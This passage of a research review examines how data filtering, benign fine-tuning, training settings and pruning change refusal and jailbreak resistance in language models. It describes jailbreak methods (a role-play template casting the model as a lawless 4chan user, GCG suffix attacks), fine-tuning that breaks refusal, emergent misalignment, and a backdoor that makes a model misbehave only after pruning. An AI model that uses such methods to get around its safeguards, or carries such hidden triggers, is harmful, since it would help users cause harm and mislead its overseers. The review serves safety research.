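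Losing these examples probably does some harm. Rosser and Lee (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 25,000 examples and tried to remove seven behaviours by filtering the data. For most of the behaviours, including bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid, targeted removal worked no better than random removal. The exception was refusal, which became less frequent when they removed the examples most associated with it. SafeTulu therefore improved despite losing much of Tulu's safety data, and a version that left those collections unfiltered might do better. This would be easy to test, because Reddy and colleagues released a tool that can filter only chosen parts of the dataset.

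### Tracing broad harm back to insecure code

Before building SafeTulu, Reddy and colleagues tested their method on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it harmful in unrelated ways. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively.

Reddy and colleagues took two models fine-tuned on insecure code and collected their harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples by how similar their gradients were to those of the harmful answers. A random insecure example outscored a random secure one 60% of the time for a Qwen model (AUC 0.604) and 87% of the time for a Mistral model (AUC 0.865).

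The Mistral result shows that gradients can link training examples to harmful behaviour that looks nothing like them. But the link appeared only after fine-tuning had made the model harmful. The AUCs before fine-tuning were 0.552 and 0.431, close to chance, so the method would have been little use for screening this data in advance. SafeTulu depends on screening data in advance, so its jailbreak results are much better evidence for the filter than this test is.

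The link also did not carry over reliably between models. When the fine-tuned Qwen model scored the examples against Mistral's harmful answers instead of its own, the AUC fell to 0.247, so secure code usually got the higher score. Paulo and colleagues found that gradient scores from one model were generally less effective for filtering another model's data. SafeTulu's single ranking from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model helped models from three families, but each might have gained more from a ranking of its own.

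A high AUC doesn't guarantee that removing the top-ranked examples will help much. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on bad career advice, which made 45% of its answers to a broad set of questions misaligned. Removing the fifth of the data with the highest gradient scores only reduced this to 40%. In another test, with an equal mix of good and bad advice, a safety classifier called WildGuard told the two apart almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 compared with 0.9171 for gradients. Filtering by gradient still worked at least as well. Some bad examples do more damage than others, and an AUC based on good and bad labels doesn't measure that difference.

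### Replacing gradients with concept directions

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to find harmful training data with less compute. Standard influence functions, which include LoRIF, compare each training example with particular harmful answers, so they can match examples on incidental wording. One test answer encouraged violent revenge but also mentioned privacy and speech laws. The standard method linked it to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food.

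Concept Influence replaces the harmful answer's loss with a concept direction, a direction in the model's hidden states that tracks a trait. Kowal and colleagues mainly used one for "evil". If v is that direction and a(x) is the hidden state for a test text x, the score of a training example z is

score(z) = ∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z),

where H⁻¹ is the curvature correction. For the revenge answer, this score pointed to training data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

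This takes as long as the standard method, so Kowal and colleagues derived two shortcuts. They dropped the curvature correction, ignored that the same weight change affects different texts differently, and replaced the remaining gradient with a difference between hidden states. The resulting score, Projection Difference, measures how much further along v the training answer is than the model's own answer. The simplest version, Vector Filter, leaves out the model's own answer. DataShield's compliance shift score has the same form as Projection Difference but uses a compliance direction.

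| Method | What it computes | Time for 1,000 examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vector Filter | v · a(training answer) | 57 seconds |
| Projection Difference | v · [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)] | 142 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Gradient of v · a(x), with curvature correction | 1,170 seconds |
| Standard influence function | Gradient of the loss on a test answer, with curvature correction | 1,161 seconds |

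The times for the two gradient methods don't include calculating the curvature correction. The derivation gives no upper bound on the error from the shortcuts, so the case for using them depends on experiments.

The most realistic experiment used the English part of OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Kowal and colleagues ranked the data by its expected effect on the "evil" trait, then fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on larger and larger shares of it, starting with the safest examples. A judge model rated the answers from 0 to 100 for how evil they were, and a benchmark of multi-turn conversations measured how well the model followed instructions.

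| Training data | Evil score | Instruction-following score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | 38 |
| All examples | 2.3 | 67 |
| Safest 5%, chosen by Vector Filter | 0.8 | 67 |

Training on more data generally made the model better at following instructions but also slightly more harmful. Training on the 5% chosen by Vector Filter gave the full gain in instruction-following with only a sixth of the increase in the evil score, the best result of any method. Concept Influence did slightly worse than standard influence functions on the smallest shares of the data, but better above 10%.

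These results don't apply directly to refusal. The model had not been trained to refuse, and the evil scores were all tiny on a 100-point scale. Some of the harmful data may also have been easy to spot, because 2% to 3% of OpenAssistant is toxic.

### When cheap filters are enough

Filters that need little compute tend to match or beat gradient-based methods when the harm in the training data resembles the harm being tested for. In Kowal and colleagues' tests on emergent misalignment, these filters did better than standard influence functions on bad medical advice and extreme opinions. The filters were much less reliable on maths solutions with deliberate mistakes, where Vector Filter sometimes completely failed to find the harmful examples.

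Rosser and Lee found that methods that need less compute can work much better than gradient methods on openly bad data. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 benign ones and removed half of the mixture. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 18.7% to 13.9% with random removal, 12.2% with a gradient method, 2.7% with a probe on the model's hidden states, and zero with a judge model that read the text.

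Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Xiao and Aranguri, found the same on a full-sized dataset, the 378,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers used in a later stage of training OLMo 2. Training on these pairs had made the model more likely to answer harmful requests that came with formatting instructions. Removing the 30,000 pairs ranked highest by a direction in the model's hidden states cut these harmful answers by 63%, more than a gradient method or a judge did. Scoring the dataset this way took 12 hours of H100 time, compared with 128 for the gradient method. But many of the top-ranked pairs were openly bad, with a preferred answer that complied with a harmful request and a rejected answer that refused it.

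Most of Tulu 3 has no such visible warning signs, and filtering with gradients did beat filtering with a judge there. Reddy and colleagues didn't compare SimpleLoRIF with any filter based on hidden states, such as LARF or DataShield, so a method that needs less compute might do just as well on Tulu 3.

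## Refusal lost without the worst examples

Removing the most damaging examples protects a model only if training on the rest does much less harm. In experiments that Guo and colleagues reported in September 2026, training on the rest still did a lot of harm. They fine-tuned models on either 100 randomly chosen benign examples or the 100 that should have been safest, and in both cases the models then complied with more than half of the harmful requests.

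### Fine-tuning on 100 random examples

Guo and colleagues tested three versions each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B: the standard release, one with extra training on 256 safety examples, and one with extra training on about 10,000 harmful requests with refusals that GPT-4o had written. The researchers then updated all the weights for five epochs on examples from Alpaca. GPT-4o mini judged the answers to the 330 HEx-PHI requests. These attack success rates (ASRs) are averages over two random seeds.

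| Model | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1, standard | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5, standard | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% |

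The extra safety training reduced the ASR to zero but gave little protection against fine-tuning. The Llama version with 256 safety examples ended up less safe than the standard release. Training on 5,000 examples did more damage than training on 100 in only one of the six cases.

Dolly gave similar results, with ASRs between 64.5% and 79.6% after 100 examples. The ASR of a Llama model trained to refuse through direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, rose from zero to 67.0% after 100 Alpaca examples.

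### Choosing the examples that should be safest

Gradient-based filters rely on the assumption that some benign examples push the weights in directions that weaken refusal, which is called gradient conflict. To test how much this matters, Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca's examples in two ways and trained Llama 3.1 on the 100 with the least conflict.

For the first ranking, they followed He and colleagues in comparing each example's gradient with the gradient of harmful answers. The second ranking came from Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, who found that outliers and examples with very short answers are especially damaging. (Length alone is a poor guide, because the examples that LARF ranked as least damaging also had short answers.)

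| Llama 3.1 version | 100 random examples | Lowest 100, harmful-gradient ranking | Lowest 100, outlier ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

With the first ranking, training on low-conflict examples instead of random ones lowered the ASR by 23.5 points for the standard model and 28.8 points for the version with 256 safety examples, about a third in each case. Guo and colleagues still describe the damage from the two kinds of examples as "comparable", and say that this rules out gradient conflict as the primary cause. Elsewhere they say, more accurately, that conflict affects how severe the damage is, but refusal can collapse without it.

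The outlier ranking was less useful. It lowered the ASR for two versions of the model, but for the third, the low-conflict examples did 7.2 points worse than random ones. That difference may be noise, because the paper gives 63.4% in one table and 59.6% in another for what appears to be the same experiment with random examples.

Even with the better ranking, the standard model's ASR rose to more than eight times its original 6.2%. This is discouraging for data removal, because choosing the best 100 of about 50,000 examples is far more selective than removing the worst fifth.

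### Why the earlier result was 3.8%

When He and colleagues trained on their 100 lowest-ranked Alpaca examples, the attack success rate was only 3.8%. The two experiments used the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, so these settings alone can't explain the gap.

| | He and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Ranking score | Two-sided | One-sided |
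| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Batch size and epochs | 20 and 5 | 20 and 5 |
| Harmful requests | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
| Judge | GPT-3.5, counting only scores of 5 | GPT-4o mini, counting unsafe answers |
| ASR, 100 random examples | 13.0% | 76.2% |
| ASR, 100 lowest-ranked examples | 3.8% | 52.7% |

The ranking score is probably a large part of the answer. Guo and colleagues describe using the one-sided score, which He and colleagues had already found unreliable. On Alpaca, the examples it ranked lowest gave an ASR of 53.1%. The 3.8% came from the two-sided score, which Guo and colleagues didn't test. Their experiment therefore shows that a weak ranking can't protect Llama 3.1 under these conditions, but not whether a better one could.

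The examples at the bottom of the one-sided ranking did four times as much damage as random ones for Llama 2, but about a third less than random ones for Llama 3.1, so the closeness of 53.1% and 52.7% doesn't mean much.

The model matters as well. Guan and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random Alpaca examples and tested it on HEx-PHI. Its average harmfulness on a 1-to-5 scale went from 1.18 to 1.13, so the training did essentially no harm. The choice of HEx-PHI over AdvBench is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap between 13.0% and 76.2%. He and colleagues found that random examples did about twice as much damage to Llama-3-8B as to Llama 2. The judges may account for some of the remaining difference, but no one has run both judges on the same answers.

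Llama 3.1 doesn't always lose its refusals this easily, though. In the DataShield experiments, 1,000 random Alpaca examples did much less damage, and the 1,000 with the lowest gradient scores left the model safer than before fine-tuning. Ranking examples can therefore make a large difference for this model, at least when random examples do less damage.

### Refusal as a routing problem

Guo and colleagues attribute the collapse to a failure of routing. On this view, a model learns about harmful subjects in pretraining, and safety training mainly teaches it to refuse when they come up. The last layers connect these subjects to refusal, and small changes to those layers' weights can break the connection while leaving the model's knowledge intact.

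The first part of their evidence uses the Fisher matrix, which estimates how sensitive a model's behaviour is to small changes in its weights. For each harmful request in a sample, they computed gᵢ, the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal. They then averaged over the N requests:

F = (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢ gᵢᵀ.

The largest eigenvalue of F is the *sharpness*, and its eigenvector is the direction in which the behaviour is most sensitive to changes in the weights. If the weights move a small distance α in that direction, the KL divergence between the model's original and new predictions is roughly ½ × sharpness × α².

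Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradients for two refusals are (3, 1) and (3, −1). The rows of F are (9, 0) and (0, 1), so the sharpness is 9. Moving the first weight by 0.1 changes the predictions by about 0.045, while moving the second by the same amount changes them by 0.005, so a training step that moves the first weight does nine times as much damage as one that moves the second equally far.

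For refusals, the sharpest direction accounted for an average of 49% of the curvature that Guo and colleagues measured, compared with 27% for science questions. Refusal therefore seems to depend on fewer directions. Extra safety training reduced the sharpness by a factor of about 100 in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised it again, but only near the output. In the last layer's down-projection, the matrix that produces the feed-forward block's output, sharpness rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold in the equivalent test with science questions.

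This pattern fits the routing explanation, but the change in sharpness could be a result of lost refusal rather than its cause. The gradients in F shrink as safety training makes the model more confident in the refusals, especially here, because the sample came from the 10,000 examples used for that training. Benign fine-tuning makes the model less confident, so the gradients grow. Sharpness could fall and rise for this reason alone, although that wouldn't explain why it kept falling in the middle layers after fine-tuning and rose only in the last ones.

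### Copying hidden states between models

Guo and colleagues next examined how the model processes a harmful request. They converted the hidden state at each layer into scores for the next token, as if that layer were the last. The refusal margin is the highest score among words that begin refusals minus the highest score among words that begin compliant answers. A positive margin means that the model tends towards refusal at that layer.

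In the model with 10,000 safety examples, the refusal scores rose through the later layers and ended higher than the compliance scores. After benign fine-tuning, the refusal scores still rose, but the compliance scores rose earlier and further, and ended higher.

To find out which layers control the outcome, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the same harmful request through the model before and after fine-tuning. At one layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's hidden state with the one from the earlier model, at the position where the answer begins, and let the remaining layers run. The effect of the patch is

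effect = (patched margin − fine-tuned margin) / (original margin − fine-tuned margin).

If the margin was 6 before fine-tuning and −4 after, a patch that brought it to 1 would have an effect of 5/10, or 50%. Patching the final layer restored 96.9% of the original margin. The reverse patch, from the fine-tuned model into the earlier one, made the margin negative.

Guo and colleagues conclude that computation in the final layer is the main cause of the change, but this test can't show that. After the final layer, a model only rescales the hidden state and converts it into token scores. Copying that hidden state copies almost the whole prediction, so the patch would restore nearly all of the margin wherever the damage had occurred. The results for earlier layers are more informative. The effect grew with depth in those layers, which could mean that the damage is concentrated late or that it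 builds up across many layers. Swapping the weights of individual layers between the two models would better distinguish these possibilities.

The more modest claim that fine-tuned models keep much of what they need to refuse has stronger support. DataShield found that a fine-tuned model could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones but had become more compliant. Using a different measurement, *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* found that fine-tuned models kept the overall shape of their loss on harmful content with every fine-tuning method tested. This suggests that safety behaviour had shifted rather than disappeared.

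### Recovery with ten safety examples

If the model still has most of what it needs to refuse, very little training should restore refusal. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, training on 10 safety examples brought the ASR back to 0% in both model families. After fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

Refusal also partly returned without any training. Guo and colleagues made the fine-tuned Llama models start their answers with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". The ASR fell from 85.7% to 34.9% for the version with 256 safety examples and from 59.6% to 2.1% for the version with 10,000. They argue that the models must have kept their knowledge about safety, because a fixed phrase can't add any. But "I'm sorry" is usually followed by a refusal in ordinary text too, so a model without safety training might also refuse after that phrase. Guo and colleagues didn't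 include such a model for comparison.

Recovery worked much better here than in Qi and colleagues' experiment, where mixing 500 safety examples into the fine-tuning data restored only part of the lost safety. Part of the reason may be that those 500 examples made up only about 1% of the data. Guan and colleagues found that adding as few as five safety examples to a set of 100 damaging ones consistently made the model less harmful. Order probably matters too, because when safety training comes last, no Alpaca examples follow to undo it.

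This makes a short round of safety training a serious competitor to filtering, and it needs far fewer resources. But a model that has just trained only on safety examples might refuse too many harmless requests, and Guo and colleagues didn't measure this. They tested general ability with multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, which can easily miss over-refusal. Most scores changed little, but in the versions with 10,000 safety examples, accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions fell by 10.6 points for Llama and 13.0 for Qwen after recovery from the 5,000-example runs.

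### How much damage comes from the training settings

The collapse may instead have happened because the training was too aggressive. Guo and colleagues repeated their experiments with LoRA and with adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM), which updates all the weights but looks for solutions where small changes to the weights don't raise the loss much. The table shows the results for the standard Llama 3.1, which started with an ASR of 6.2% and a score of 68.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

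| Method | ASR, 100 examples | ASR, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full fine-tuning | 75.4% | 71.2% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| ASAM | 63.3% | 68.5% | 59.6% | 35.9% |
| LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.2% | 65.3% |

Full fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered the model's MMLU score by 13.6 points. After 5,000 examples, the score was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Nobody would deploy that model, so its ASR is weak evidence about normal fine-tuning. The learning rate may have been too high. Guo and colleagues used 0.00005, while Guan and colleagues used 0.00002 for similar Llama and Qwen models, following the recommendations of a popular training tool.

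However, general damage can't fully explain the loss of refusal, which seems easier to break than general knowledge. After full fine-tuning on 100 examples, the standard Qwen2.5's MMLU score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%, but its ASR rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

LoRA is closer to how many people fine-tune, and its results are much less alarming for small datasets. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that training a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse can also make it answer harmful ones. But in a control experiment, after LoRA training on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples, Llama 3.1 8B's average harmfulness on AdvBench was 1.00 out of 5, compared with 1.01 before. That run lasted 250 steps, so the lack of damage wasn't just a result of stopping early.

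With 5,000 examples, LoRA protected the models much less. Llama's ASR reached 44.8% although its MMLU score fell by only 3.3 points, so a general loss of ability is a less likely explanation for the unsafe answers. Qwen's ASR was only 9.1%. Guo and colleagues used their rankings only with 100 examples, so they didn't test whether filtering would help in the 5,000-example LoRA runs, where it would be most useful.

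### Searching for safer settings

Researchers usually run these experiments once with fixed settings, as *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out, and few had varied the learning rate. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) systematically varied the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs when fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat and a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on Dolly. They also varied gradient accumulation, which adds up gradients from several batches before each step and so has much the same effect as a larger batch.

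Lower learning rates and more gradient accumulation generally made the models safer. To check that these settings hadn't just prevented learning, Kim and colleagues trained for more epochs and measured instruction-following on MT-Bench, where a judge model scores answers from 1 to 10. The table shows Llama 2's results, with attack success rate (ASR) measured by keyword matching on AdvBench.

| Method | ASR, Dolly | MT-Bench, Dolly | ASR, Alpaca | MT-Bench, Alpaca |
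| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default settings | 15.96% | 4.46 | 18.46% | 4.98 |
| Best settings | 4.62% | 4.89 | 8.08% | 4.67 |
| Weight averaging | 2.70% | 4.33 | 3.08% | 5.38 |

Better settings prevented more than half of the damage without removing any examples. They also helped other models trained on Dolly, reducing the attack success rate from 63.5% to 13.3% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and from 49.0% to 18.3% for a small Phi-3.

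The improvement was smaller on harder requests. On jailbreak prompts, the best settings lowered Llama 2's ASR only from 57.5% to 48.9%, and its score on harmless prompts of a similar style fell from 80.5% to 74.8%. The AdvBench figures may also somewhat overstate the improvement, because Kim and colleagues don't report choosing the best settings on separate requests.

Weight averaging is meant to keep the model close to its original weights. After each training step, it updates a running average:

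average ← η × average + (1 − η) × current weights.

In the version that gave 2.70% on Dolly, η was 0.25. With this formula, the original weights' share of the average would shrink by three quarters at every step, falling below one millionth after ten steps. The average would be almost identical to the current weights and couldn't offer much protection. The method that produced these results therefore probably gave more protection than the published formula would.

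Kim and colleagues conclude that poor training choices cause much of the safety loss that others had blamed on the data, but their own results show that the data matter too. Llama 2's attack success rate was 0% after training on 15,000 examples from Orca, another instruction dataset, compared with 15.96% after training on a similar amount of Dolly. With 50,000 Orca examples, the rate was still only 0.19%, although the model scored better on MT-Bench than it had after Dolly.

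Kim and colleagues also added random noise to Llama 2's weights, without any training. As the noise increased, refusal disappeared while the model's MT-Bench score fell only slowly. They also found that fine-tuned models whose weights had moved further tended to have higher attack success rates. If a large enough change in almost any direction can break refusal, choosing better examples will help most when training moves the weights only a little. With aggressive training settings, even well-chosen examples may move the weights far enough to break refusal.

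Other data-based defences have the same weakness. In *AsFT* (2025), two of them, SafeInstr and BEA, worked well only within a narrow range of learning rates, and the models quickly became more harmful outside it. A filter that works at one learning rate could fail at a higher one.

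## Pruning an aligned model without retraining

Pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero, can make a chat model better at resisting jailbreaks, prompts that wrap a harmful request in text meant to get round refusal. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) found this improvement in two of the three chat models they pruned. They used Wanda, which removes small weights that receive weak inputs, and did no further training. By contrast, Kim and colleagues broke Llama 2's refusals just by adding random noise to its weights.

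### More refusals at 20% sparsity

The researchers wrote 225 harmful tasks covering misinformation, cybercrime, hate speech, dangerous practices such as drug abuse, and other illegal activities. They put each task into ten jailbreak templates, making 2,250 prompts. In one template, the model must play Kevin, a 4chan user who ignores laws and morals.

The experiments tested 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2, both unpruned and with 10%, 20% and 30% of the weights in their attention layers set to zero. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 sorted the responses into refusals, failed attempts and correct answers. Failed attempts also counted as successful jailbreaks, so a pruned model couldn't look safer just by writing nonsense.

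Llama 2 refused more often as sparsity rose to 20%. The improvement averaged 8.5% across the five categories, though the paper doesn't specify whether this is relative or in percentage points. At 30% sparsity, Llama 2 resisted the jailbreaks less well than before pruning.

Vicuna improved moderately, and Mistral, which refused least often before pruning, hardly changed. Hasan and colleagues concluded that pruning helps most when a model already has strong safety training, since Llama 2 was the only one of the three trained for safety with human feedback. That is plausible, but the three models come from different families and differ in many other ways.

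Pruning only the attention layers worked better than pruning the feed-forward layers or all layers. Attention layers hold about a third of Llama 2's weights, so pruning them to 20% sparsity removes only about 6% of the model's weights.

Hasan and colleagues ran two smaller tests on Llama 2 with requests from AdvBench. In one, they put the requests into their templates. In the other, they ran ten requests through GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a request.

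| Attention sparsity | Refusals, 5,720 template prompts | Refusal rate | Successful GCG attacks, out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 5,699 | 99.63% | 4 |
| 10% | 5,704 | 99.72% | 5 |
| 20% | 5,706 | 99.76% | 4 |
| 30% | 5,695 | 99.56% | 0 |
| 40% | not tested | not tested | 4 |

Neither test adds much, so the case for a protective effect depends on the 2,250 prompts. On the template prompts, failures fell from 21 to 14 at 20% sparsity, which could easily be chance. Hasan and colleagues call the GCG result at 30% statistically significant (p = 0.03), but an exact test on the same counts gives about 0.09, and at 40% the attack worked as often as without pruning.

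### Sharper attention or weaker comprehension

Hasan and colleagues explained the effect through attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes each new one. For each token, the model divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the ones before it. The pruned models concentrated this weight on fewer tokens.

To see which tokens gained, the researchers measured how the harmful task's tokens split their attention between other parts of the task and the template around it. If a token in "make a bomb" gives 0.3 of its attention to the task and 0.7 to the Kevin story, it scores 0.3. The average over all task tokens, layers and attention heads peaked at 20% sparsity, as did refusals. This may explain the refusals, since the pruned model attends less to the story and more to the request inside it.

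Hasan and colleagues also compared perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. When the pruned and unpruned models had similar perplexity on a harmful task alone, the pruned model had higher perplexity on the jailbreak version. They took this as a sign that pruning acts as a regulariser, removing weights fitted to quirks of the training data and so helping the model handle unusual inputs. In a separate test on simple linear regression, Wanda lowered the average error on new data in 11 of 12 settings, but by about 2% at most.

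This evidence is only correlational. With four sparsity levels tested, two curves could easily both peak at 20% for unrelated reasons, and nobody changed the attention pattern directly to see whether refusals changed too. The higher perplexity could also mean that pruning made the model worse at processing odd text, in which case it might refuse jailbreaks only because it can no longer parse them.

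Hasan and colleagues tried to rule this out with capability tests. These are the results for Llama 2.

| Test | Unpruned | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 48.3% | 48.1% | 47.5% | 47.0% |
| Grade-school maths | 19.7% | 17.8% | 18.2% | 15.5% |
| Finding a number in a long document | 52.2% | 52.6% | 52.0% | 48.7% |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 6.94 | 7.02 | 7.16 | 7.26 |

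A general loss of comprehension is unlikely to explain the increase in refusals. The scores barely fell at 20% pruning, where refusals peaked, and fell further at 30%, where refusals declined. Confused answers counted as successful jailbreaks, so they could not have raised the refusal count. In one published example, the pruned model refused in character, beginning "KEVIN: Oh, man, I can't satisfy your request".

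But pruning might have damaged the model's ability to follow elaborate instructions, which role-play jailbreaks depend on and none of these tests measured. Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) found in *UniComp* that after Wanda removed half of its weights, Llama 3.1 8B kept 84% of its performance on knowledge tests but only 73% on following instructions. If something similar happens at lower sparsity, the jailbreak templates might fail because the model is worse at following them. Putting harmless requests into the same templates would have helped to check this, and would also have shown whether the pruned models refused too much.

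### What happens at higher sparsity

People who prune a model to make it faster usually remove far more than 6% of its weights. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) includes tests of three ordinary models pruned throughout by weight size, with Wanda, or with SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those it removes. The figures are attack success rates (ASRs) on harmful requests.

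| Method and sparsity | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unpruned | 7.7% | 7.3% | 3.0% |
| By size, 20% | 8.0% | 9.0% | 2.7% |
| Wanda, 20% | 9.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| SparseGPT, 20% | 9.0% | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| Wanda, 50% | 22.0% | 16.3% | 3.7% |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 17.3% | 14.3% | 5.0% |
| Wanda, two of every four | 29.0% | 29.3% | 21.7% |
| SparseGPT, two of every four | 25.0% | 18.7% | 17.0% |

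With 20% of the weights set to zero, no method changed the ASR by more than 2 points in either direction. At 50%, Wanda more than doubled the ASR on Qwen and Llama but hardly changed it on OLMo. The bottom two rows also have half the weights set to zero, but in the fixed two-of-four pattern. This pattern removes important weights wherever a group of four contains more than two of them, and it raised the ASR on all three models.

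Unfortunately, the fixed pattern also provides most of the speedup. Von Rad and colleagues found that removing half of Llama 3.1's weights with Wanda made the model 72% faster with the pattern but only 2% faster without it.

The models pruned in the fixed pattern also refused more harmless requests. OLMo refused 2.5% of ordinary Dolly requests before pruning, 6.9% after pruning with Wanda and 8.7% after pruning with SparseGPT, so pruning made it less helpful as well as less safe. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* is mainly about an attack in which someone prepares a model to misbehave only once a user prunes it. Developers therefore need to test a model's safety both before and after pruning.

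Von Rad and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B separately. The table shows the share of malicious requests that each model refused, so a higher share is safer.

| Method, half the weights removed | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpruned | 87.0% | 91.0% |
| Wanda | 77.9% | 85.9% |
| SparseGPT | 80.1% | 81.9% |
| Wanda, two of every four | 59.5% | 83.8% |
| SparseGPT, two of every four | 68.3% | 79.4% |

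Every pruned version refused less than the original. The worst result came from Llama after Wanda pruning in the fixed pattern, which had also lost much of its ability. Its score on grade-school maths fell from 76.8% to 4.4%, and its general-knowledge score was close to chance.

The same study's jailbreak results seem unreliable. Llama resisted 91.0% of jailbreaks after Wanda pruning, up from 87.0%, which seems to support Hasan and colleagues. But Qwen's rate fell from 87.0% to 35.0% with ordinary Wanda pruning and only to 81.9% with the fixed pattern, which would be strange if both figures were right. Many numbers in the jailbreak column also reappear, to two decimal places, in the column for malicious requests, often for a different model or method, so some were probably copied into the wrong place. The judge agreed with human labels on only 8 of 13 jailbreak answers, compared with all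 13 for malicious requests.

This matters for the study's conclusion that a compressed model's general performance doesn't predict its safety (a correlation of −0.04), because the safety score used in that correlation includes the jailbreak results. The advice to test safety directly is still sound, since refusal also fell on the more reliable tests.

### Counting only the losses

Light pruning can look worse than it is if researchers count only the refusals that disappear. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, removed the smallest 10% or 20% of the weights from six models and gave each model 100 harmful requests. They reported how many requests each model refused before pruning but answered afterwards, and how many responses changed in either direction. Subtracting the first number from the second gives the number of new refusals.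 The results for 20% pruning follow.

| Model | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Net change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14 | 10 | −4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 | 2 | −5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 7 | +3 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 5 | −2 |

Li, Huang and colleagues concluded that pruning severely destabilises safety, but three of the six models refused more requests after pruning than before. At 10% sparsity, no model refused fewer requests overall. Pruning clearly changed which requests the models refused but had little consistent effect on how many. A developer may still care about each request that a model newly fails to refuse.

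Even these changes might be partly an artefact of the scoring. The models could write only 64 tokens, and a keyword search counted any answer containing "illegal", "dangerous" or "harmful" as a refusal. A small change in wording could change the label without making the answer more or less harmful.

Removing whole layers does much more damage than removing individual weights. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) cut between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models refused 66% to 97% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest before pruning and 29% to 51% afterwards. Their ability to do maths and call software tools almost disappeared, with scores at or below 7% of the original. Other models lost 20% of their individual weights, a larger share than an eighth, with little harm, so a sparsity figure is hard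 to interpret without knowing the kind of pruning.

Some of that loss may be incoherent text, because Dhoka and colleagues searched for refusal phrases and didn't judge whether the other answers were harmful. A toxicity classifier can make the opposite mistake and count incoherent text as safe. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) found that toxicity scores fell close to zero for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 heavily pruned by removing its smallest weights, because the model no longer wrote real language. On question-answering tests, by contrast, bias generally stayed the same or got worse with pruning. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids both mistakes by sorting answers into genuine refusals, incoherent failures and harmful compliance.

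Hasan and colleagues counted a model's failed attempts to answer as jailbreaks, so some of the apparent loss of safety in the reversal they found at 30% pruning might have come from worse answers instead of more dangerous ones.

### Scoring weights on refusals

The choice of sample texts for Wanda can determine whether a pruned model still refuses harmful requests. Chhabra and Khalili (2025) compared two sets in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*. One contained ordinary Alpaca instructions with the safety-related ones removed, and the other contained harmful AdvBench requests paired with refusals from Llama 2. With each set, they removed half the weights and tested the models on 100 other AdvBench requests, both plain and with a suffix designed to break refusal. The table gives the attack success rates (ASRs).

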